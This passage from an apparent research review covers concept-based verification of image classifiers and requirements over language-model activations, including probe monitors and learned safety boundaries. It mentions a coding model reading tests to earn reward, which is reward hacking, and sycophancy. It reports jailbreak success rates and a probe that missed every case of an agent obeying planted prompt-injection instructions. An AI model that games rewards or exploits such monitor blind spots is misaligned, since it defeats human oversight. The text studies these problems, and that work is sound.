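| Range of w₁ and w₂ | Corner | Wheels | Ears | Violation ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
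| 0 to 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0 to 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 to 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 to 1 | (1, 0.6) | 1 | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| 0.6 to 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Over the whole square, the rule fails by 0.1 at the origin. Over the smaller square, with the same head and concept map, it holds everywhere by at least 0.02. Which result matters depends on the activations that real pictures produce, and we can't determine those from the algebra. If no picture produces activations near the origin, the failure is harmless. But if a truck in fog produces (0.2, 0.2), the head classifies it as a truck while the score for ears is 0.06 higher than the score for wheels, and the proof over the smaller square doesn't cover that picture.

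### The experiments on RIVAL10

Mangal and colleagues tested their method on ResNet18, a widely used image classifier. They used RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes such as truck, plane and frog, with each photograph labeled for 18 attributes. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training photographs have it. For trucks, the relevant attributes are wheels, metallic, rectangular, long, tall and text. Pairing each of these six with each of the other twelve gives 72 candidate rules for trucks, and doing the same for every class gives 522 in total. They used the labels only to produce these candidates, which an expert could also write by hand.

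The classifier is right on 96.73% of the test photographs. The affine map has an R² of 0.786 on them, so it accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. Mangal and colleagues attempted proofs only for rules that hold on more than 95% of the training data, since a rule that often fails on real photographs is unlikely to be provable.

For the scope, they used boxes drawn around the activations of photographs, in three ways. They didn't use every possible input because most arrays of pixels are noise, and a failure on noise reveals little.

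| Photographs inside the box | Result for trucks and cars |
|---|---|
| All that the classifier assigns to the class | The largest violations |
| Only those it assigns correctly | Smaller violations for every rule |
| Groups with similar patterns of neurons, one box for each (11 for trucks, 10 for cars) | Smaller still, with different rules holding in different boxes |

No rule was violated in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes, but each of these boxes contained only a single input, because the lower and upper limits were equal in every coordinate. A proof over such a box tells us almost nothing more than running the classifier on that photograph.

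Mangal and colleagues expected smaller violations in the second row because a classifier should obey the rules more often when it is right. The result doesn't confirm this reasoning, because the box for correctly classified photographs lies inside the box for all photographs, so its largest violation can't be larger. Removing any other photographs could not have increased the violations either.

Mangal and colleagues also tried to verify CLIP itself as a classifier, which needs no affine map. They centered each box on the class's average embedding and set its extent in standard deviations. The solver found a counterexample to every rule, even when the box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation each way. The largest violation grew from about 0.3 in those boxes to about 6 at two standard deviations. Violations can exceed 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines, because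 cancelling the embedding's length makes them scale with that length. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness, and that the violations often come from noise in the scope.

A successful proof therefore shows that the head's output and the concept readings agree over some set of activations. This result applies to actual trucks and wheels only under three more assumptions. CLIP's vectors must represent what the words mean, the affine map must translate the classifier's activations correctly, and the set must contain the activations of the images that matter.

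### Do CLIP's vectors mean what the words mean?

Since the proofs hold only relative to the concept map, Mangal and colleagues checked the map by measuring how often each rule holds on test photographs of its class. For trucks, the rates were high except for rules about text. This is useful evidence, but it can't distinguish a vector for "wheels" from a vector for "things typical of trucks". Either vector would score higher than "ears" on nearly every photograph of a truck, whether or not its wheels are visible. Since RIVAL10 also labels the attributes in each photograph, one could test for this by comparing trucks whose wheels are visible with trucks whose wheels are hidden.

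Comparing two concepts also produces an answer when the image contains neither. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier and kind of map, and found that "tail" usually outscored "beak" on photographs of trucks. They suggest that other things in the pictures may be responsible. The rule "metallic > tail" also often failed on trucks that the classifier had labelled correctly.

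Dankworth and Schwalbe object that words are ambiguous and that CLIP may confuse terms whose visual difference is small, such as "circle" and "octagon". That difference matters a great deal for traffic signs. They add that the method reads a single layer, while simple visual concepts may be clearest in earlier layers and fade in later ones.

Captions that combine several concepts can also be unreliable. Mangal and colleagues suggest that a single caption could combine "wheels and metallic", instead of joining two statements with "and". But *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP fails to capture which attribute belongs to which object when it compares an image with a text. A caption about a red car and a blue truck may therefore match a picture of a blue car and a red truck. A linear probe can recover the correct pairing from the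 image embedding, but training the probe requires labelled images, which Con_spec was meant to avoid.

### Does the translation into CLIP's space work?

ResNet18 misclassifies one test photograph of a plane as a ship, while CLIP, given the same photograph, classifies it correctly. When Mangal and colleagues translated ResNet18's activation into CLIP's space and classified it there, the result was also "ship". The translated embedding differs enough from CLIP's own embedding of the photograph to change the class, so the translation is not exact.

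Whether this is an error depends on what the rule is for. If the reading should describe what ResNet18 extracted from the picture, "ship" may be correct, since ResNet18 did classify the plane as a ship. The rule "if the classifier answers truck, wheels must be stronger than ears" calls for this kind of reading. The Audi requirement calls for a reading that describes what is actually in front of the camera, so there "ship" is wrong.

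Hu and colleagues used this disagreement to find faults. They examined the 145 test photographs that ResNet18 misclassifies and CLIP classifies correctly. For 61 of them, the translated activation also gave a wrong class, so they attributed the error to the encoder. For the other 84, the translated activation gave the right class, which suggests that the encoder worked correctly and the error came from the head.

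This diagnosis depends on a good map, so they tested the diagnosis by deliberately damaging the classifier. When they randomised a few neurons' weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. But when they damaged only one block inside the encoder, it attributed 3,064 errors to the head and 1,183 to the encoder. So a translated activation can look right even when the encoder is at fault.

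### Which activations do real images produce?

The scope is the hardest of the three problems, and it predates Con_spec. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) covered only small neighbourhoods of test images because realistic inputs are so hard to define, and Mangal and colleagues still call defining them an unsolved challenge.

A box is a poor description because it limits each coordinate separately and so admits every combination of values within those limits. Linear programming also selects the least realistic combinations. It finds the maximum at a corner of the permitted region, where at least 503 of the 512 coordinates are exactly at their lower or upper limit because there are only nine inequalities for the predicted class. Each limit may come from a different photograph, and a single photograph is unlikely to reach so many extremes at once.

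A box can also be too small. If CLIP's 512 coordinates were independent and normally distributed, only about one image in 20 billion would fall within two standard deviations of the mean on every coordinate. Real coordinates are correlated, so the actual share is higher. Still, a box can exclude many activations that real images produce while including others that no image produces.

Several smaller boxes can follow the data more closely than one large box. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses boxes to detect unfamiliar inputs. It groups training samples that activate the same neurons, merges the groups into 30 clusters, and draws a box around each cluster. A proof would have to show that the rule holds in every box, and a new image may fall between the boxes, where the proof doesn't apply.

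An image generator placed in front of the network can also define the scope. Hanspal and Lomuscio improved on this approach. *Generate and Verify* (2020) is an early example, and Ladner and colleagues describe a recent one, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition. The benchmark's generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, and four other numbers control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and its estimate must be close to the distance the generator received. The scope is a small range for each of these five numbers, instead of limits on thousands of pixels.

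The proof then depends on the generator. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) collects points in a generator's latent space that correspond to similar driving actions, and treats every point between them as an image that corresponds to those actions too. This is a further assumption, because a point between two others may not produce an image of a similar situation.

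In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) use probability to define which inputs a requirement covers. They use a flow, a network that can run in both directions and transforms a simple, known distribution into the distribution of the data. They build it so that the most typical inputs, up to any chosen share of the total probability, correspond to a region around the origin that linear constraints can describe. A requirement can then cover, say, the most typical 90% of inputs. In a search for low-confidence digits like that of Xie and colleagues, the flow likewise kept meaningless noise out of the counterexamples. However, the 90% is the flow's estimate, which may be wrong for unusual images.

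Such generators and flows describe images, so the verifier has to analyse the encoder, a step the Con_spec theorem had made unnecessary. Fitting a flow to the activations instead might avoid this.

One can also prove something about a vehicle without describing images. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway with a camera and a neural network. They left the camera and the network out of the analysis and computed which sequences of network outputs guarantee that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. A monitor can then check the outputs during use, but the proof does not show that the network will produce acceptable outputs.

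### From proof to monitoring

Mangal and colleagues suggested checking their rules at run time, and in 2025 Hu and colleagues, including members of the same group, built a run-time monitor. For each new image, it compares all pairs of the 18 concepts and checks whether the resulting pattern looks more like those from ResNet18's past successes or its past failures. CLIP is right on 98.79% of the test photographs, so it could catch ResNet18's mistakes itself, but Hu and colleagues consider it too slow to run alongside ResNet18. Their monitor needs only the affine map and the stored concept vectors.

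The monitor's reported accuracy is about 80%, but its figures for ordinary misclassifications are much weaker. Across all classes, it caught 16% of the mistakes and accepted 95% of the correct answers. The rates for individual classes range from 50% to 100%, but each is based on only a handful of mistakes because ResNet18 makes so few. The monitor did better on images altered to mislead the classifier. For one standard kind of alteration, it caught 68% of the altered images and accepted 79% of the unaltered ones.

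Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, start from a complete English sentence instead of single words. Their example requires an experimental NASA rover, once it is on a designated path, to keep moving and reach the traffic cone. A language model rewrites the sentence in a restricted form of English that allows only one reading. The original is ambiguous, so the model usually produces several versions, and the engineer chooses among them by accepting or rejecting scenarios in which they differ. Another tool translates the chosen version into temporal logic, which can express the order of events. CLIP then compares each camera image with captions. "The rover has met the cone" counts as true if the cosine similarity between the image and a matching caption is above 0.4.

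An engineer can therefore write this requirement in everyday words and have a program check it over a sequence of images. This check does not prove the requirement, and the threshold of 0.4 partly determines what "met the cone" means.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, prefer to write requirements over an explicit description of the objects around the vehicle and how they relate, rather than over internal activations. The perception system would output this description. They argue that this suits a requirement such as avoiding a collision, which is a matter of objects, distances and time. The description should include uncertainty and allow the answer "unknown", which a comparison between two concepts does not. The perception system still has to recognize a pedestrian from pixels, and they acknowledge that sensor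 noise and unfamiliar conditions will introduce errors into the description.

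## How are such requirements stated for language models?

Researchers can measure whether a language model meets a requirement over concepts, but they cannot yet prove it for the whole model. So they state the requirement as a limit on a quantity computed from the model's activations, such as a probe's score for "harmful" while the model writes. In a few cases, they also use statistics to support a claim about new inputs.

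### Why proofs don't reach whole language models

A proof needs a compact description of the inputs it covers. For an image, that can be a range of values for each pixel, but text consists of separate tokens, so "every text of up to n tokens" is an enormous list. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that this list grows as the vocabulary size to the power n, and that a verifier treating the model as a black box may have to try every entry. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of exactly ten tokens. A more structured set, such as all texts that fit a given grammar, can be described without a list, but nobody has a grammar for harmful requests.

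The size of the models is the other obstacle. Verifying the robustness of a ReLU network is NP-complete, and every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. In practice, memory often runs out first. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives the example of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, whose weights take about 4 gigabytes before the verifier has stored any bounds. Dividing the weights between two graphics processors cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks, and the method completed a proof for an image classifier. But when the verifier had to split the problem into cases, most of the memory went to extra parameters for each neuron, so dividing the weights doesn't remove the limit.

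Two other papers from 2026 indicate the scale that proofs have reached. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits, the parts of a network that are enough to reproduce its behaviour, and proved that each circuit matches the full network over a region of inputs. On small image classifiers, this took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit on average. Testing sampled inputs instead found circuits in less than a second, but at most 47% of those circuits matched the network throughout the region. For language models, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof for one skill, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. The proof covers a declared set of prompts and a mechanism built for the purpose, rather than the one GPT-2 had learned.

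Verifying only the head, which worked for image classifiers, helps less for language models. A language model's head produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on hundreds of tokens, so a proof about the head alone would cover only a single step.

One can still prove something about a system that contains a large model if the requirement doesn't depend on that model's output. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides a robot's control system in two. A large model summarises camera images and instructions as a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 neurons, chooses the action from this list and from safety sensor readings, such as distances to obstacles. The requirement is that for certain sensor readings the small network must not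 choose certain actions, whatever the list contains. It therefore holds even if the large model misinterprets the scene.

This is verification over a learned representation, but the requirement doesn't refer to any concept in it. Such a requirement works for collisions because a distance sensor can detect them. No sensor detects that a user is being deceived, so it wouldn't work for deception. The guarantee is also statistical, because the verification tool works partly by sampling. It certifies regions where, with a chosen probability, at most a chosen share of the volume breaks the rule. Outside those regions, a separate program checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

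### Limiting what a model expresses

Fel and colleagues start from the observation that very different models can do equally well on a task. A coding model that solves a problem and one that reads the tests to find the expected answers may earn the same reward. A requirement selects among such models:

minimise R, subject to ω ≤ ε

where R and ω are again the task loss and the violation, and ε is the violation one is willing to tolerate. Training with the penalty λω need not keep ω below ε, so someone has to measure ω afterwards, and the result holds for the prompts they tried.

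For an expression requirement, a probe reads the activation z_t after each token t of the model's answer, and a function ρ turns the reading into a cost that is never negative. The violation is

ω = average of Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ(q(z_t))

over prompts and over the answers the model gives to them. The discount γ is at most 1, and lower values give later tokens less weight. With γ = 0.99, a harmful token in position 200 counts for only 14% as much as one in position 1.

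A requirement can also limit the mean or maximum token cost instead of the sum, which changes which answers it allows. Suppose an answer of 200 tokens contains ten harmful tokens with a cost of 3 each, and the rest have a cost of 0. The undiscounted sum is 30, the mean is 0.15 and the maximum is 3. If the model then adds 200 harmless tokens, the mean halves and the other two stay the same. A limit on the mean can therefore allow a short harmful passage if the answer is long enough.

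The activations used to compute the score may come from the model being trained, a frozen copy of it, or a separate model that reads the text. If they come from a frozen copy, the score depends only on the text, so the requirement limits what the model writes. Training can also lower a score based on the model's own activations by changing how it represents the same text, so the requirement then limits its internal representations too.

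A model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it, and a rule against any trace of "harmful" in the activations would penalise that recognition. Fel and colleagues' requirement therefore limits only the harmful content that the model produces. The probe then has to separate harmful content from talk about harm, since the model may well name the danger when it refuses.

### Limiting what a decision depends on

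A reliance requirement asks whether the output would change if the concept changed. Fel and colleagues take a single number s(z) from the head and measure the effect ν of changing the activation along the concept direction v. They square the effect, so that raising and lowering the output both count:

ω = average of ν(z, v)²

If v has length 1, the concept coordinate of the activation z is z·v. One can delete this coordinate, which replaces z with z − (z·v)v, or replace it with another example's coordinate. Either way, ν is the change in s. ν can also be the slope of s along v, which gives the effect of a very small change.

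Suppose the program that screens résumés and must not score by gender has an activation with only two entries, experience and gender, with gender coded as −1 or 1. The table gives ν² for an applicant with experience 4 and gender −1, where the swap changes gender to 1.

| Score computed by the head | Slope | Deletion | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| experience | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| experience + 0.5 × gender | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
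| max(0, experience + gender − 4) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first head meets the requirement even though gender is still in the activation. The third outputs 0 for this applicant and 1 for an otherwise identical applicant of the other gender, but only the swap detects this difference when measured on this applicant. Averaging over applicants helps because all three measures equal 1 for the other applicant. When the head is a weighted sum, as in the first two rows, the measures always agree on whether the head relies on gender.

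Some of Fel and colleagues' other measures multiply the slope by the coordinate z·v. These also fall to zero if the encoder stops representing gender along v, which is more than the requirement asks for. All of the measures rely on the assumption that moving along v changes only gender. If v also reflects career breaks, for instance, the requirement also forbids the program to use those.

A language model produces text rather than a score, so one must first choose a number for the requirement to constrain. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, Fel and colleagues use the margin by which the model prefers one answer to another. The requirement allows the model to represent that an answer agrees with the user, but this must not affect the margin.

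### Rules that apply only in some contexts

A reliance requirement can also depend on what else is present. Fel and colleagues write such rules as

ω = average of Σₖ cₖ(z) ν(z, vₖ)²

where cₖ(z) is 1 if context k is present and 0 otherwise, and vₖ is the direction that the head should ignore in that context. Both come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a longer list, here 300. People can then look at the images that activate a feature and give it a name.

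They tried this on an image classifier, with a rule for recognising English springer spaniels: rely on the tongue if it is visible, otherwise on the ears. The formula can only specify what to ignore, so "rely on the tongue" has to become "ignore the alternatives when the tongue is visible". Nobody had to mark tongues or ears in any photograph. Maps of the image regions that influenced the trained classifier centred on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears when it wasn't, and hiding parts of the image confirmed this. This evidence is empirical, and the rule depends on the features as well as on the head. If the tongue feature also responded to pink collars, a collar would make the classifier ignore the ears even when the tongue was hidden.

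For language models, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, write conditional rules to check while the model runs. They defined 23 concepts, including topics such as taxation, behaviours such as threatening, and instructions to the user such as "click". A small network reads these concepts from the activations at each token, and rules combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Their rule for phishing, messages that trick people into giving away information, is

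create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

A concept counts as present if it has appeared anywhere in a window, which in the experiments was usually the whole conversation. The concepts in a rule can therefore come from different messages. This helps catch a scam that unfolds slowly, but it can also join two unrelated remarks.

An advantage of such rules is that people can read and dispute them. For example, the rule against election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", which, taken literally, also forbids a neutral summary of a party's manifesto. A single classifier trained on examples of propaganda might make the same mistake, but nobody could find it by reading the classifier.

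Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the rules on Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, in nine categories of misuse. The average AUROC was 0.99, and the rules flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on closely related topics. A classifier trained on the misuse categories flagged 7% of such conversations on average and 35% for phishing. They also tested four categories in Spanish and Mandarin, where the rules caught between 86% and 98% of misuse even though the training examples for the concepts were in English. However, GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, which may make the task easier than real use. On two sets of ordinary conversations from other sources, the rules flagged 8.8% and 0.8%. These measured rates are not guaranteed to hold for other conversations.

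### Learning the boundary of a safe region

Someone has to name the concepts before writing any of these rules. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, instead learn the requirement from texts that people have labelled only as safe or unsafe. A small added layer turns the model's activation into a list of features u, and the safe region consists of every u for which

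φₖ·u ≤ ξₖ for each k = 1, …, K.

Each inequality is a linear probe with its own direction φₖ and threshold ξₖ, and a text counts as safe only if it satisfies all of them. Training pushes safe examples inside every boundary and each unsafe example outside at least one. The safe region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

Suppose a model has two features, u₁ and u₂, and the safe region is u₁ ≤ 2 and u₂ ≤ 3. The point (4, 1) is unsafe because it exceeds the first boundary by 2, and the nearest safe point is (2, 1). Chen and colleagues use the same idea to correct the model as it writes, without changing its weights. Before each token, they look for the activation closest to the current one whose features lie inside the safe region, and the model continues from that activation.

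This search takes only a few approximate steps, so it doesn't guarantee that every corrected activation satisfies the inequalities. An exact search would guarantee this, but only for activations at one layer, and the safety of the text would still depend on whether the boundaries separate safe text from unsafe text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks a rigorous theory, so its reliability has been measured but not proved.

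They measured it with standard attacks, prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded before | Attacks that succeeded after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, but the corrected Ministral model could produce incoherent text under many of the attacks. An ordinary neural network of similar size classified safe and unsafe text more accurately than the polytope on all three models, but worked less well for correcting them. Accuracy at detecting unsafe text is therefore a poor guide to how well a boundary works for steering.

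People work out what each boundary means only after training, by looking at what crosses it. In one analysis, one boundary responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying, although training had used no such categories. Chen and colleagues needed about 20 to 30 boundaries for good results, and many of these rarely had any effect. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate set for each of 14 categories of harm, so each set has a name from the start. With features from a sparse autoencoder, two boundaries worked best for 12 of the categories on Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies between about 95% and 99%. The tests used only text from the same collection as the training data, so these figures don't show how well the boundaries fit other kinds of text.

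### Checking plans with a calibrated probability

In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) look for a space that separates correct judgements about a robot's plan from incorrect ones. A language model writes the plan as a short program. A second language model, the interpreter, judges whether the plan obeys a rule in plain English, such as "Yield to pedestrian", and gives its reasons. For the training examples, people also write the rule in temporal logic, and a program called a model checker examines every possible run of the plan to determine whether the plan obeys it.

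A small network then maps a numerical summary of the plan and the interpreter's reasons into a ten-dimensional space. It learns to separate cases where the interpreter's verdict matches the model checker's from cases where it doesn't. Yang and colleagues call the first group "safe", so a plan that runs someone over counts as safe if the interpreter correctly classifies it as breaking the rule. The summary comes from a separate text model, so the method doesn't use the planner's own activations.

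The method needs no formula or model checker to assess a new plan. In one example, the interpreter classified a plan as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". The plan's position was closer to the centre of the "unsafe" group, which suggested that the interpreter was wrong, and the method gave a 97.1% probability that the plan obeyed the rule. The model checker confirmed that it did.

That probability is a statistical guarantee based on a calibration set of 400 further plans, and it assumes that new plans come from the same distribution. It is an average over all positions at least as close to the centre as the new plan's, so the probability for a plan at the outer edge of that area is likely lower.

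Yang and colleagues report accuracies of at least 95% for a driving simulator and a similar ground robot, and at least 90% for a walking robot and a drone with different rules. The walking robot and the drone fall outside the calibration distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover their measured accuracy.

### Turning a probe into an alarm

The simplest requirement for a running model is that a probe's reading stay below a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers first used probes to study what information a model's layers contain and later turned them into safety monitors. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it can score each token and raise an alarm mid-answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) names accuracy as one obstacle to wider use, because legitimate security work can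 look like an attack and a service that blocks too many conversations becomes unusable. The extra computation is another obstacle, unless engineers build the probe into the software that runs the model.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduces computation by examining only the unclear cases more closely. Its monitor starts with a linear probe and stops there if the probe already gives a clear answer. Otherwise, it adds terms that multiply pairs of neuron values, then triples, and so on. These terms can detect informative combinations of values even when each value is uninformative by itself. On harmful prompts to four models with up to 30 billion parameters, the extra terms improved accuracy over a linear probe by up to 10% for some kinds of harm. Stopping early performed about as well as always computing every term, though again these results are measured and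 not proved.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) explains how a threshold can also carry a statistical guarantee. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent safe cases. If more than 5% of all safe cases scored above that threshold, the chance that none of the m did would be less than 0.95ᵐ. For m = 59, that is just under 5%. So 59 safe cases are enough to say, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of new safe cases will raise an alarm. The guarantee assumes that the new cases resemble the old ones, and it covers only false alarms, not how many harmful cases the monitor will catch.

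The cases must also be whole tasks rather than single readings. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a task involves ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. When a probe scores every token, its readings are not independent, so this calculation does not apply and the false-alarm rate has to be measured on complete conversations.

Gao tested probes for predicting whether an AI agent would carry out instructions planted in the web pages, emails and other material it reads. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, raised them in 19% and 20% of cases.

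## How can one tell that a probe reads the concept it is named for?

A good test score shows that a probe can predict its labels from a model's activations. This is the weakest of four claims that people make about probes. The claims increase roughly in strength, but a probe can pass the test for a stronger claim and fail the test for a weaker one, so each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
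|---|---|---|
| Decodability | The activations contain information that predicts the concept | Compare the probe with one trained on random labels |
| Ownership | The probe reads this concept and not a related one | Remove the related concepts, or use examples in which the two come apart |
| Causal use | The model's output depends on what the probe reads | Delete or change that part of the activation and watch the output |
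| Transfer | The reading stays correct on new kinds of input | Test on data that someone built in a different way |

Not every use of a probe needs all four properties. A monitor needs decodability and transfer, because it has to be right about any input it receives. It doesn't need causal use, because a monitor that detects gender in résumés works equally well if the screening program ignores gender. A proof with a probe in its precondition needs the same two properties as a monitor, because the proof doesn't cover cases in which the probe misses the concept.

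A reliance requirement also needs causal use, meaning that the model's output depends on the direction the probe finds. Suppose a probe finds gender along a direction that the head doesn't use, while gender affects the score along another direction. Deleting the probe's direction doesn't change the score, so the program appears to meet the requirement while still scoring by gender. Ownership, meaning that the probe reads the concept it is named for, matters for all of these uses whenever two concepts don't always occur together. If a probe named "harmful" really reads "mentions a weapon", the monitor will flag history essays that mention weapons and miss fraud that doesn't involve them.

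### Four questions about the same activations

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a probe reads something other than the concept it is named for. The study used arithmetic because every intermediate quantity has a name and a known value. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer comes from 3 × 7 = 21, which also produces the carry, 2. A probe named "last digit" could therefore succeed by reading the product 21 rather than the digit 1.

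They studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Pythia. They defined 108 concepts, such as digits, carries and sums, and used only problems that the model solves correctly. They took activations from five layers at the equals sign, just before the model answers, and preprocessed them in three ways. This gives 4,860 combinations of model, concept, layer and preprocessing method, which they call cells.

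One test of decodability starts by averaging the activations for each value of a concept, such as each last digit from 0 to 9. The second step is to find directions along which these averages differ more than they do when the values are randomly shuffled. The third is to check whether the values form a recognisable curve along those directions, such as a circle on which 9 sits beside 0. This third step does not apply to a yes-or-no concept like "harmful", which has only two values.

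To test ownership, they delete the directions of related concepts, using a list they fixed in advance, and fit the curve again. Let g be the strength of the evidence for the curve over a simple smooth trend, and g′ the same quantity after the deletion. Then:

the concept owns the curve if g′ > g, and otherwise inherits it from a related concept.

To test for causal use, they replace the part of the activation along the curve's directions with its average. They measure how far this shifts the model's score for the correct answer, then subtract the shift from doing the same along random directions. A cell counts as active if the difference is at least 0.5 on the model's logarithmic scale, which by itself changes the odds of that answer by a factor of about 1.6.

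Without preprocessing, 89% of cells passed the decodability test, but the directions for most pairs of concepts overlapped more than chance would explain. Of the 1,330 cells that received an ownership verdict, 19% owned their curve. Owned curves affected the output about as often as inherited ones (41% against 42%), so ownership did not predict causal use. Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed every test.

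That last number makes probes look worse than they are, because a curve that loses a little of its evidence counts as inherited even if strong evidence remains. The last digit of a product follows from the product of the last digits, so Kumar and colleagues expected the test to call it inherited, which it did in all 30 of its cells. This is harmless because the two can never disagree. The result is more worrying for concepts that go together in the training examples and separate later.

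The verdict also depends on the list. Kumar and colleagues could draw up lists from the rules of arithmetic, but still had them for fewer than half of their concepts. Nobody has a comparable list for "deceptive". The study also used a single prompt format, so it doesn't address transfer to other formats.

### Random labels as a control

A probe that is itself a neural network might learn a task from any activations that identify the input. If so, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for this. The paper's probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

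One check is to give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train a second probe of the same design on these tags. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the second probe can only memorise which word has which tag. The original probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the second probe's accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
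|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task, but its results show that it could have memorised nearly everything. Judging by selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were 0.6 points less accurate than those on the first but 5.4 points more selective, perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

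Later work agreed that probes need a control but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the best solution is pure memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control on a model with random weights and found much lower accuracy than on the trained model. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

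*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to a particular shortcut. The paper uses probes to separate successful from failed states in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Such a probe could do well using only a state's position in the text, by predicting the success rate at that position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but otherwise randomises the labels. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

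Training a probe on random labels can show that it is too powerful, but not that it follows the wrong property. A linear probe that reads "mentions a weapon" instead of the concept it is named for can't learn random labels, so it still scores as highly selective.

### Removing the concept and watching the output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's activations. Deleting one direction, as in the reliance measures of Fel and colleagues, often isn't enough, because a second probe may find the same property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore train a linear probe, delete the directions it uses, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Then they pass the altered activation to the rest of the model.

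Deleting many directions damages a model whatever they represent, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. They used BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and the task was to predict a word from the last layer's activation.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Words predicted before removal | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
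| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe easily detects where a phrase starts, but BERT predicts words slightly better when that information is removed. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase result shows that a model can carry information without using it where the probe finds it.

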